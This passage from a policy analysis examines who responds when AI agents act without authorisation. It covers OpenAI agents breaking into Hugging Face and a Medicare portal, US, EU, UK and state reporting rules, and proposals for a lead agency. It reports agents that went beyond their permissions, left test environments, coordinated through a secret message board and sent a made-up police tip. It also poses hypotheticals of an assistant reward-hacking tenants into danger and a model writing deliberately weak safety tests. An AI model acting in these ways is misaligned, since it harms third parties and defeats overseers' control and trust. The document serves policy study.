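This reading depends heavily on a recital, and the company could describe the same use as research. Companies that signed the Code have also promised to assess risks during development and to stop if the risks become unacceptable. But a company that trains a model outside the EU, uses it only there and never sells it may have no obligations to the AI Office under the Act, however capable the model is.

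### Staff, access and self-reporting

Virkkunen has said that the EU has enough tools to deal with AI systems that escape control, according to Arab48. Using those tools will require staff, and Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people a few days before the new powers began. The Omnibus requires adequate resources for the office, but leaves the amount to the EU's budget process. A scientific panel of 60 experts also advises the Commission. One of them is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the Code.

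Before August, the Commission depended on companies to give it access to their models voluntarily. In May 2026 OpenAI offered it access to a cybersecurity model, but Anthropic had not given it access to Claude Mythos after four or five meetings, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. The UK's AI Security Institute, which has no power to compel access, had already tested Mythos. The Commission can now demand access. It was also building its own secure test environments, according to etailment.

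ENISA has only a marginal role. A Commission spokesperson named it as one of three bodies that might use the access OpenAI offered. Under the Code, companies report breaches to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities. ENISA might therefore learn of a stolen model only if another law required a report or the AI Office passed on the information, even though stolen files are much closer to ENISA's usual work.

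The AI Office also relies on companies to notice and report their own failures. Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their first incidents before disclosing them publicly, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But by November, Virkkunen said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She told ECO and other outlets that companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

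A deadline that starts when a company learns of its model's involvement in an incident doesn't help if the company misses the incident. The Code requires signatories to look for incidents, including in police and media reports, but it is hard to prove that a company should have looked harder. Outside evaluators may find some dangerous behaviour the company overlooked, but the company chooses them, and they mostly test the model rather than monitor what it does in the laboratory every day.

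## Who leads the response when an AI system escapes its operator's control

Companies may be slow to notice what their agents are doing, and governments have no settled plan for responding once someone does. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September. In July, other agents, which OpenAI was testing, broke into Hugging Face.

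### The Hugging Face break-in

The behaviour behind the attack appeared in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments.

The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI, and Hugging Face detected it first. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, but it did not know whose agent it was (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had hired outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. Going to law enforcement was natural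 because the attack looked like a crime from Hugging Face's side.

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the events from a presentation OpenAI gave at a security conference. OpenAI learned almost by accident that it was responsible. After an internal investigation, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, but The Record noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint.

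OpenAI then chose its own investigators. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped establish what the models had done on OpenAI's and Hugging Face's networks and to third parties, while METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risk, assessed the models' behaviour (OpenAI (2026)). OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their 91-page analysis and OpenAI's 37-page report both appeared on 26 August. OpenAI concluded that its alignment had failed as much as its security.

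After a plane crash, the National Transportation Safety Board decides for itself what to investigate. Here OpenAI, whose agents caused the damage, set the limits of the investigation and excluded most of the weeks in which it had missed the warning signs. The police could have used search warrants, but only to investigate a suspected crime. No American regulator could, on its own authority, have ordered OpenAI to stop the agents on the grounds that they had escaped.

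### The Medicare portal

The Australian government's response is easier to follow because a minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to parliament in November. The table is based on Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, except for the last row, which is based on the same publication's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Dates are in Australian time.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Power used |
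|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent researching medical spending breaks into Medicare's statistics portal | None, as nobody in government notices |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI has recorded the break-in during a review of past agent runs | None; the company reviews its own records |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox where Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, takes tips about security flaws | None; OpenAI offers the information |
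| 11 September | Services Australia's security team reads the email | Control of its own systems |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw, tells the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and takes the portal offline | Control of its own systems |
| 16 September | ASD asks OpenAI for more information | A request, not an order |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learn of the break-in | None |
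| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces a taskforce and a forensic investigation | The government's general authority over its agencies |

Services Australia treated the incident as the "security vulnerability" that OpenAI's email described. Its staff checked the flaw, rated the impact low and searched their logs. A briefing for the minister described the incident as having no regulatory implications. This was a reasonable way to handle a vulnerable website, especially since OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

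On 19 September, someone in the minister's office asked whether Services Australia had involved the AI Safety Institute. Garrett McDonald, the agency's security chief, replied that it had not, because it had first tried to deal with the matter "from a cyber incident perspective". That approach was a poor way to find out about the agent. The institute might have asked why the agent carried on after the portal refused its requests, and whether OpenAI was running others like it.

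Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government and had told it in an unacceptable way. OpenAI attributed the delay since August to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The taskforce is also considering whether anyone committed a crime and whether the law is suited to capable AI. Computer crime laws usually depend on what a person knew or intended, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have told the agent to break in.

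Services Australia could switch off its portal without permission, but only OpenAI could switch off the agent. OpenAI's sole control over the agent hardly mattered by September, because twelve weeks had passed. It would matter a great deal in a faster incident, such as an agent spreading through hospital networks.

### Who leads on an American cyber incident

The United States has had a plan for serious cyber incidents since July 2016, when President Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41). It divides the federal response into three jobs:

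- The Justice Department, acting mainly through the FBI, leads "threat response", which means collecting evidence, identifying the attacker and disrupting the attack.
- The Department of Homeland Security leads "asset response", which means helping victims limit the damage and warning others at risk. CISA now does this job.
- The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support.

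The victim still runs its own systems. The agencies form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group when an incident is significant, meaning it is likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, the economy, public safety or similar interests. They formed one in December 2020 after Russian hackers got into federal networks through SolarWinds software.

PPD-41 defines a cyber incident as an event on or through a computer network that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computers or the information on them. The definition doesn't mention an attacker, so it covers the Hugging Face break-in, although that was probably not a significant incident. The definition would not cover an AI agent that used valid access to send false but ordinary-looking orders to a supplier.

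PPD-41 divides responsibilities in a way that suits a human enemy better than a runaway agent. In the Hugging Face case, the FBI's usual task of finding out who did it was settled as soon as OpenAI came forward. The urgent question was then whether any other agents were still active, but PPD-41 does not assign anyone to make a developer check. It also could not give an agency new power over a private company, because it is an instruction from the president to his own officials.

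If an escaped model copied itself onto hacked servers, the FBI might be able to get a warrant to delete it. In 2021, a court allowed the FBI to delete malicious code from hundreds of privately owned email servers in the United States without telling the owners first. But that warrant rested on evidence of a crime, and prosecutors might struggle to identify one if nobody had instructed the model to act as it did.

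The statutory definition of an incident, in section 3552 of title 44 of the U.S. Code, is broader in one respect. Its first part covers an occurrence that endangers information or a system "without lawful authority", but its second part also covers violations of law, security policies, security procedures or acceptable use policies. If a federal agency's AI agent learned to skip identity checks on benefit claims, the first part might not apply, because the agent would have permission to use the system. Skipping the checks would probably violate a security procedure, though, and so fall under the second part. The definition applies to federal agencies' own systems, not to an AI developer's.

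### The reporting rule that is still under review

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will extend mandatory reporting to much of the private sector. CISA estimated that its proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, including energy, health care and information technology, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). They would have to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours.

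The rule is late and was still under White House review on 11 November 2026, after CISA submitted the final version on 1 October (MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026)). Until it takes effect, CISA can only encourage organisations outside the federal civilian agencies to report. Once it does, CISA will be able to subpoena those that don't report, and the government will be able to enforce the law in court (Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026)).

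The proposed CIRCIA rule covers an incident only if it jeopardises information or a system "without lawful authority" and is "substantial". Whether the rule covers an AI agent that acts on its own depends mostly on those two phrases, which the final version could change. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) lists serious effects on safety, major disruption of operations and a substantial loss of confidentiality among the tests for whether an incident is "substantial".

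An agent that breaks into another company's servers has no lawful authority, whatever its reasons, so an American hospital network that suffered a serious attack like the one on Hugging Face would have to report it. But if the hospital's own scheduling agent used its normal permissions to cancel a thousand operations, a lawyer could argue that the agent had authority and that no cyber incident occurred.

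The Medicare break-in would probably not have been substantial enough to report under CIRCIA, since Australian officials rated its impact as low. CIRCIA also puts the duty to report on the organisation that suffers the incident, and the 72 hours start only when that organisation has reason to believe something happened. Services Australia didn't know about the break-in until OpenAI emailed it. Under a rule like this, CISA would not receive a report until the victim learned of the incident, and the developer would have no duty to report an incident on someone else's system, even if it already knew about it.

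CISA's new voluntary reporting form, released on 9 November, includes a question about whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider. A victim could tick "hacking" if an AI agent broke into their systems, but CISA would learn little from that about why the agent did so.

### AI as the source of an incident

At NIST's workshop in May 2026, Raunak and Cihon distinguished their two categories of incident by the role AI plays. AI is the "object" of a cybersecurity incident and the "subject" of an AI-induced one. They took their working definition of a cybersecurity incident from a CISA playbook, which also uses the phrase "without lawful authority". *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), presented at the same workshop, lists several roles AI can play and counts incidents in which AI is a victim or target as fitting that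 definition.

The Hugging Face break-in fits both categories because Hugging Face faced a normal cyber incident with an unusual attacker, while OpenAI faced a malfunction of its own product. Under NIST's plan for separate guidance, the two companies' response teams would have consulted different documents about the same event.

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA named incidents like OpenAI's "SI control incidents", where SI stands for super intelligence, in a voluntary list of ten practices for organisations that train and test AI agents. National Law Review called the list the first government effort of its kind. According to its report, the term covers significant uninstructed actions by one or more agents that compromise the rules, controls or security measures the operator uses to define the task or ensure human oversight. A "near-miss" is an event that could foreseeably have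 become such an incident but did not.

A control incident is a broader category than losing control of an agent, because it doesn't matter whether the operator could stop the agent. If an agent gets out of its test environment and an engineer shuts it down one minute later, that can still be a control incident. The harm also need not involve computer security. The agencies' examples include unauthorised payments, messages to outsiders and the movement of physical equipment.

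### The exclusion of prompt injection

An action is "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it. The agencies therefore treat an agent's action as instructed if it results from a prompt injection or a backdoor deliberately planted in the model.

Suppose AI email assistants at two companies each send a customer list to a stranger. The first does so because it read an email with hidden instructions to send the list. The second had asked the stranger for help with a task and decided he would need the list. The first case is a cybersecurity incident and the second is a control incident, though the leaks affect both companies' customers in the same way.

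The exclusion makes sense because response teams already have procedures for attacks, and mixing the two kinds of case would make it harder to learn how often agents misbehave without outside influence. But nobody can tell the cases apart without reading the assistant's logs. Hugging Face could not have classified the attack against it on 16 July, because the evidence was on OpenAI's computers.

The definition is harder to apply to groups of agents. Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents collaborated through a secret message board. If one agent proposes an attack and another carries it out, the first has arguably instructed the second. The most sensible reading treats the agents as a group, since nobody outside it told any of them to attack. The definition's reference to "one or more" agents supports this. Whether to group them would be less clear if the first agent belonged to another company.

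### A voluntary route for reports

The October practices cover the whole response, but the ones on reporting are the most relevant to who is in charge. Under them, a developer should notify everyone whose systems its agent compromised, including systems it used only to reach the final target. The developer should also meet any legal duty to report to CISA or law enforcement. After that, it should voluntarily send details of control incidents and near-misses to NIST's testing centre CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. These reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why.

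One escape could produce a report to CISA about the broken server and reports to CAISSI and the NSA about the AI agent. The agencies do not say which of the three leads the response. CAISSI is probably best at working out why a model misbehaved, but it can't make the developer hand over its logs.

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive at Mitiga, objected that NIST's practices are for the laboratories, while the victims were not training or testing agents. Between July and October, four laboratories disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents, and about half affected an outside party. OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so a slightly later notice could have arrived after the evidence was deleted. Mitiga sells security services, but that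 doesn't undermine the point about logs.

The same article mentions an Anthropic model that sent a made-up tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. The incident went undetected for 72 days. If the model used the normal channel for tips, it compromised no police computer and CIRCIA would not apply. The incident would still fit the new definition, because the model contacted outsiders without permission. Before October, it was not obvious which US agency should receive a report of such an incident.

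Although the practices are voluntary, National Law Review expects courts, insurers and customers to use them to judge whether a developer behaved reasonably. A Senate bill would also require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

### NIST's plan for Part A and Part B

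In the longer term, NIST intends to update its main incident response guide, Special Publication 800-61, according to its Internal Report 8621, which summarises the May workshop. MeriTalk reported that NIST is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and a "possible" Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. NIST has set no deadlines.

If NIST finished only Part A, a hospital's response team would have instructions for a diagnostic model that somebody had poisoned, but not for one that had learned to miss a disease on its own. The team might not know at first which problem it had, so it would make sense for both parts to begin with the same steps, such as preserving the model and its logs, and to differ only after the team understood the cause.

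The workshop's 400 or so participants also recommended contract clauses on notification, audit rights and evidence. ExecutiveGov reported that model providers, resellers and cloud companies may each control records that a response team needs. Without such clauses, a hospital that buys an assistant through a reseller could spend the first day of an emergency finding out whom to call.

Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, also found that existing frameworks, including NIST's, do not adequately deal with AI systems whose reasons for acting nobody can observe. It warned that an organisation that cannot tell how far a problem extends may shut down much more than it needs to.

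### California and New York

California already requires some of the reports that federal agencies only request. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

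The Californian definition covers four situations:

- someone steals or alters a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk, such as an attack that kills more than 50 people, causes actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

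Loss of control alone therefore counts only if somebody is hurt. The Medicare break-in would almost certainly not qualify. The Hugging Face break-in might qualify under the fourth item, if the agents deceived OpenAI and their behaviour made a catastrophe materially more likely. The law excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, but a test of hacking skill isn't obviously such a test.

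The Office of Emergency Services coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires. It knows how to bring together hospitals, police and utilities at short notice, but explaining a neural network's behaviour is new to it. The law gives it no power to switch off a model. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which may encourage reporting but won't stop an escaped agent.

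New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report incidents to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The department has for years required banks and insurers to report cyber incidents within 72 hours, so its staff are used to reading such reports and questioning companies about them.

After a serious escape in January 2027, an AI developer could be legally required to report the incident to both California and New York. Reporting it to CAISSI, the federal centre that studies such models, would be voluntary.

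### Reporting in Europe and the UK, and between governments

Of the bodies compared here, the EU AI Office comes closest to being a lead agency, because it receives incident reports and the Commission can restrict a model. But the office supervises models over months and does not run emergency responses. EU-CyCLONe, a network of national crisis authorities, coordinates the response to large cyberattacks, but it was not designed for incidents centered on an AI developer.

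In the UK, the National Cyber Security Centre leads the technical response to major cyber incidents. Operators of essential services, such as water companies, must tell their sector's regulator within 72 hours about incidents that seriously disrupt a service. The 2018 regulations behind this duty define an incident by its effect on a system's security, whether or not there is an attacker. A water company might therefore have to report a serious disruption caused by a misbehaving AI agent. The agent's developer would have no such duty and would talk to the AI Security Institute only by choice.

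The UK's emergency planning assigns a lead government department to each type of crisis, and ministers meet in the COBR committee when several departments have to act. For an escaped AI system, the natural lead would be the technology department, which houses the AI Security Institute. In 2024 Tommy Shaffer Shane of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recommended that this department build the capacity to monitor, investigate and respond to AI incidents.

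When an escaped agent crosses a border, another government may dangerously mistake its actions for a state attack. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel with China for AI incidents. If an American laboratory's agent broke into a Chinese power company, the US government could use the channel to explain that it had not ordered an attack. The Moscow–Washington hotline, set up in 1963, was meant to prevent similar misunderstandings.

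But Washington can pass on only the information it has. OpenAI took about a week to identify itself as the source of the Hugging Face attack, and nearly two months to record the Medicare one. A diplomatic channel would be of little use during those weeks unless the developer noticed the attack sooner or had to tell its government sooner.

### The FTC inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, an agency official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. The inquiry reportedly began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, so that attack cannot have been its original reason.

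The FTC, however, can compel companies to produce documents and answer questions, which CAISI can't. It could compare what a developer told customers about its safeguards with what the developer's staff knew. If it found deception or an unfair practice, it could ask a federal court for an injunction.

The FTC could therefore provide facts and eventually seek penalties, but it is not an emergency responder. Its investigations often take a year or more. Its legal tests concern consumer injury and honest marketing, so a company might face little risk of FTC action if it had never promised that its agents would stay contained and their escape hurt no consumers.

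### Proposals for a lead agency

Several researchers and legislators have proposed ways to fill parts of the gap. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) argued in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report, that comprehensive emergency protocols could reduce the risk from failures of advanced AI. They focused on cases where human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with potentially catastrophic consequences.

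Most bills in Congress would provide for investigations or testing without assigning anyone to take charge during the emergency. Senator Edward Markey's Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act, introduced in September 2026, would set up a five-member body with no regulatory powers, according to ExecutiveGov. The House's ROOT CAUSE Act would put a similar board at CISA. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed having the Energy Department test advanced models, including for loss of control, and barring developers who don't take part from releasing models.

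The simplest reform would be for the president to amend PPD-41 to name a lead for control incidents. There are several candidates. CISA already helps victims and runs a 24-hour operations centre, but it has lost about a third of its staff and knows less than CAISSI about why models misbehave. CAISSI is small and has never run an emergency response. The FBI can get warrants, but a developer might consult its lawyers before contacting the FBI. The new Super Intelligence Force has the president's attention, but it is a coordinating group and may not continue after he leaves office.

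Slides on the practice of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, list several pitfalls of new reporting duties (NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026)). Deadlines can be too short for proper analysis, and companies may stop exchanging warnings if doing so could trigger a formal duty to report. Governments may also mistake a reporting mandate for the ability to respond. The forum's members would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in fewer rules. The last warning is still sound, since an agency that received reports but had no engineers to act on them would not have stopped the agents in July.

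The deadline problem is fairly easy to solve by letting companies send a short warning within a day and a full analysis later, as the Cyber Resilience Act already does. OpenAI could have told Australia in August that one of its agents had entered a government website, and explained the details in September.

A harder objection is that the right leader depends on the cause, which nobody knows at the start. If an attacker hijacked the agent, the FBI should probably lead. If the agent acted alone, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation or the developer has the most useful expertise. If one agency is assigned attacks and another is assigned uninstructed actions, both could delay their response until the logs show which occurred.

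American aviation law handles a similar uncertainty by giving the National Transportation Safety Board priority in investigating a plane crash from the start. If the Attorney General, after consulting the board's chair, finds signs that the crash was an intentional crime, the FBI takes over. Congress could adopt the same arrangement for AI, which would give victims a single number to call. CISA would lead for the first days, with CAISI assisting, and would formally hand over to the FBI if evidence of an attacker appeared.

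Whoever leads would also need a way to make a developer stop running the system, but the available measures are slow or extreme for an agent that can do its damage within hours. In the US, CISA could tell federal civilian agencies to disconnect an agent, and the government could ask a court to order a company to act. A 1934 US law lets the president close communications facilities during a war or the threat of one, but nobody has tested it on an AI data centre. The UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary regulations in an emergency that threatens serious damage, and these might include an order to shut down computers.

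The table shows the position in December 2026, including New York's rules for January.

| Place | Who is told | Who may order a shutdown | Who coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | CISA for cyber incidents, by law only for federal civilian agencies until the CIRCIA rule applies; CAISSI and the NSA voluntarily | CISA for federal civilian agencies' own use; otherwise a court, or possibly the president in wartime | FBI, CISA and the intelligence director's office for significant cyber incidents; nobody named for other control incidents |
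| California | Office of Emergency Services | Nobody under SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services in a wider disaster |
| New York | New office in the Department of Financial Services, from January 2027 | Nobody under the RAISE Act | Nobody named for AI incidents |
| European Union | AI Office for the most advanced models; national authorities for high-risk systems once those rules apply; CSIRTs and ENISA for exploited flaws in products | The Commission for models; market surveillance authorities for systems | EU-CyCLONe for large cyber crises; nobody named for all AI incidents |
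| United Kingdom | Sector regulators for essential services; NCSC and AI Security Institute voluntarily | No AI regulator; possibly ministers, through emergency regulations | NCSC for the technical response to cyber incidents; a lead department and COBR in a national crisis |
| Between the US and China | Each government, through the channel announced in September | Neither government in the other's territory | Nobody; the channel is for communication |

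## Whether misalignment fits either mandate

Most of the bodies that would hear about an escaped AI system could not order anyone to shut it down. One possible explanation is that misalignment falls between the mandates of product-safety regulators and cybersecurity agencies. The argument has three premises:

- Product-safety law applies to a product that has an intended purpose and that a company has placed on the market.
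- Cybersecurity law applies when somebody without authority compromises a system.
- A misaligned system may be neither on sale nor under attack.

If all three are true, an AI system can do harm that neither kind of body has the power to prevent.

The premise about products is too narrow for AI, because the EU's AI Act also applies when a company puts an AI system into service for its own use. The requirement of an intended purpose is easy to meet. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) points out that a company that builds a system for its own staff has arguably given it such a purpose.

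The premise about security is also partly wrong, because the intruder can be an AI agent that nobody told to break in. The premise does hold when an agent causes harm using permissions its operator gave it.

The premise about misaligned systems is clearly true. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and that METR reported in May 2026 that companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones. Harm without an attacker is also common. Brennen's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) cites a 2021 analysis of 169 AI incidents, which found that 95 per cent were unintentional. The analysis used media reports, which would miss many secret attacks, and the unintentional incidents include user errors and drift as well as misalignment.

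Researchers generally place misalignment within safety or security. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) classifies misaligned objectives as a safety problem, alongside software bugs, and reserves security for threats from deliberate adversaries. On that view, the problem is that most safety law covers only product safety.

### An assistant on sale

Suppose a German company sells landlords an AI assistant that handles tenants' repair requests. The company trained the assistant partly by rewarding it when requests were closed, and the assistant learned to persuade tenants that faults in their homes are harmless. One tenant stops complaining about her boiler and gets carbon monoxide poisoning.

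Product-safety concepts fit this case well. The assistant is on the market, and persuading people to live with a dangerous boiler is not part of its intended purpose. Cybersecurity concepts do not fit, because nobody broke in and the assistant only talked to tenants and closed requests, which it had permission to do.

The assistant is probably not high-risk under the AI Act, because handling repairs is not one of the sensitive uses the Act lists and the assistant is not part of a regulated product. If so, the company would have no duty under the Act to look for foreseeable risks before selling it. A market surveillance authority could investigate the danger to health but might find few requirements to enforce. The Act's concept of reasonably foreseeable misuse would not help much either, because the landlords and tenants are using the assistant as the company intended.

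### An agent that leaves the laboratory

Suppose a laboratory in Paris is testing an unreleased coding agent. The agent needs more computing power to finish a task, so it finds a password in an old public file and uses it to enter a Dutch hosting company's servers. OpenAI's agents did something similar to Hugging Face in July 2026.

The hosting company has suffered an ordinary intrusion, so security law applies to its side of the incident. It may have to report the break-in, and the Dutch authorities can help it recover. Security law does not give those authorities control over the agent in Paris. They would need product law for that, but the AI Act has two exclusions for research.

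Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development on an AI system or model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models built and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Recital 25 explains that the law should respect freedom of science and not undermine research.

Article 2(8) would probably exclude the agent from the Act, because the laboratory was still testing it. But that exclusion ends when the laboratory puts the agent into service, which Pistillo argues can include making it available to the laboratory's own staff. The Act could therefore apply to the same break-in if it happened after engineers had started using the agent for their work.

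Companies do not always separate the two stages. For example, Anthropic let staff use several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 late in its training. It is also unclear which parts of development the exclusion covers. Pistillo thinks it could cover everything from planning to the final safety training, or only some of it.

Location also matters, because if the laboratory were in California, the Act's rule on own use would apply only to use in the EU. Pistillo suggests the Act might still apply if the laboratory's European staff used the system's output. This would be a weak basis for dealing with a break-in, since the staff never asked for that output.

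The exclusions can also be least useful to the researchers who most need them. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) argues that publishing a system or model may void the exclusions and trigger legal duties. A university group that publishes a model with its paper could therefore take on duties that a company avoids by keeping a much more capable model in testing.

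### A model that weakens safety research

In the last situation, a laboratory asks one of its models to write tests for whether its next model deceives people. The model writes tests that look thorough but that a deceptive model would pass. The laboratory trusts the results and releases the next model.

Cybersecurity law barely applies to this case. The model edited only files it had permission to edit and damaged no outside company. A breach of integrity normally involves unauthorised changes, and the laboratory had asked the model to write the tests, though a lawyer might still argue that the bad tests qualify.

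Whether the AI Act applies to a model depends partly on why the laboratory built it. Pistillo reads the exclusion for scientific research narrowly, as covering only models developed specifically for science. A general-purpose model does not qualify merely because researchers use it, nor does research aimed at a product.

Pistillo borrows from the EU's chemicals law, REACH, to separate scientific research from product research. REACH treats research as scientific if it is done under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year. It has a separate category for research aimed at developing products or improving production. By analogy, a model that a laboratory trains to study how neural networks work would probably be exempt, while a model it builds to make training more efficient would not.

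The comparison is limited, because the Large Hadron Collider is science on an enormous scale, and today's basic research on AI may improve next year's product.

Under this reading, the Act could cover a general coding model that writes safety tests but exempt a model the laboratory built only for safety research. The specialised model would get less oversight, although its errors could do just as much damage. An authority could argue that testing the next model before its release is product research, which would bring the specialised model back under the Act. That seems the better view, but no court has considered it.

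If the Act does apply and the model poses systemic risk, laboratories that signed the EU's Code of Practice have to tell the AI Office how they have used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, is more explicit, requiring large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models. An official could learn from such reports that a model had written the tests, but would learn that the tests were bad only if the laboratory had already found this out.

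The table shows who could act in each situation.

| Situation | Who could investigate or help | Who could order a change |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs assistant on sale in Germany | Market surveillance authority; a court, if the tenant seeks compensation | The authority, if the assistant breaks a rule that applies to it |
| Test agent in Paris | Police; Dutch cybersecurity authorities, mainly for the hosting company | A court; the European Commission, if the AI Act applies |
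| Model that writes safety tests | AI Office, if the AI Act applies; California's attorney general, if the laboratory broke SB 53 | The Commission, on the same condition; no AI regulator in the US or UK |

### How far existing law and practice already go

Defenders of product-safety law reply that it has always dealt with unforeseen behaviour. The AI Act's high-risk requirements, for instance, are meant to cover unpredictable model behaviour. Raunak and Cihon class reward hacking as a malfunction, alongside hallucinations, and product regulators routinely deal with malfunctions.

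This reply is strongest where a rule limits what a product does, whatever the cause. The EU's Machinery Regulation forbids a learning machine from leaving its defined task and movement space, and under the SOTIF standard carmakers search for unanticipated dangerous situations. The reply is weaker for the repairs assistant, which has no comparable limit, and it does not help with a system that is still being tested.

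Security specialists reply that they already guard against insiders. A bank can require a second signature on large payments without knowing that a clerk is dishonest. The EU's Code of Practice counts AI models among possible insider threats, and the cybersecurity agencies' 2026 guidance recommends limited permissions and human approval for agents.

Such controls could well have stopped the agent in Paris, since an agent without internet access cannot use a stolen password. They are less reliable against the model that wrote bad tests. A second reviewer might catch the flaws, but an understaffed laboratory might use another copy of the same model as the reviewer, and that copy would probably have the same aims. Employers also use references, salaries and the threat of prosecution to keep employees honest, but these do not work on a model.

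The comparison with insiders is also more useful for deciding what a company should do than for identifying who can make the company do it. Banks use second signatures partly because supervisors inspect their controls. Outside the EU, no authority has a similar power over how an AI laboratory handles its own models.

A different reply is that governments have enough legal power but too few people who can use it. Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission considers the EU's powers sufficient, but the AI Office's evaluation unit is small.

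There is good evidence of a shortage. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on 87 papers and three workshops with federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. It lists difficulty hiring people with AI skills among the challenges common to all kinds of monitoring. Brennen adds that few organisations are prepared to respond to AI failures, and that understanding the cause of one can take weeks. She recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before deployment to cover those weeks.

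More staff would help most in the EU, where the Commission can already demand access to a model and restrict it. In the US and the UK, testing institutes would still need a developer's permission to examine an unreleased model, however many engineers they hired.

Staffing is only part of the shortage. Rao and colleagues also list detecting deceptive behaviour as an unsolved problem, so an inspector with unlimited time could read all the tests in the last situation and still miss what was wrong with them.

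These replies leave a smaller gap than the original argument suggests. The remaining gap consists mainly of capable systems that companies test or use internally, and products on sale that fall outside the categories with strict rules.

### Widening one mandate

Legislators could extend safety law to internal use. California has done so in a limited way with SB 53. On Pistillo's reading, the AI Act would do much the same in the EU without a new law, although he calls the question open. Extending the law would help with the model that wrote bad tests, and with the Paris agent once staff had started using it.

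The main drawback of stricter rules before release would be the burden on research. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* describes researchers as already facing "a maze of exceptions", which stricter rules could make worse. Legislators could reduce the burden by covering only the most capable models, which few universities can afford to train. They would also have to define when testing becomes use, or companies could avoid the rules by calling everything a test.

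Extending the security mandate would require fewer new rules for researchers. The UK's AI Security Institute already studies misalignment, and the proposed AI INSIGHT Act would give CISA a role in controlling federal agencies' AI agents. Neither would help the tenant with the faulty boiler much, because a security agency has no particular reason to check what an assistant tells tenants about carbon monoxide.

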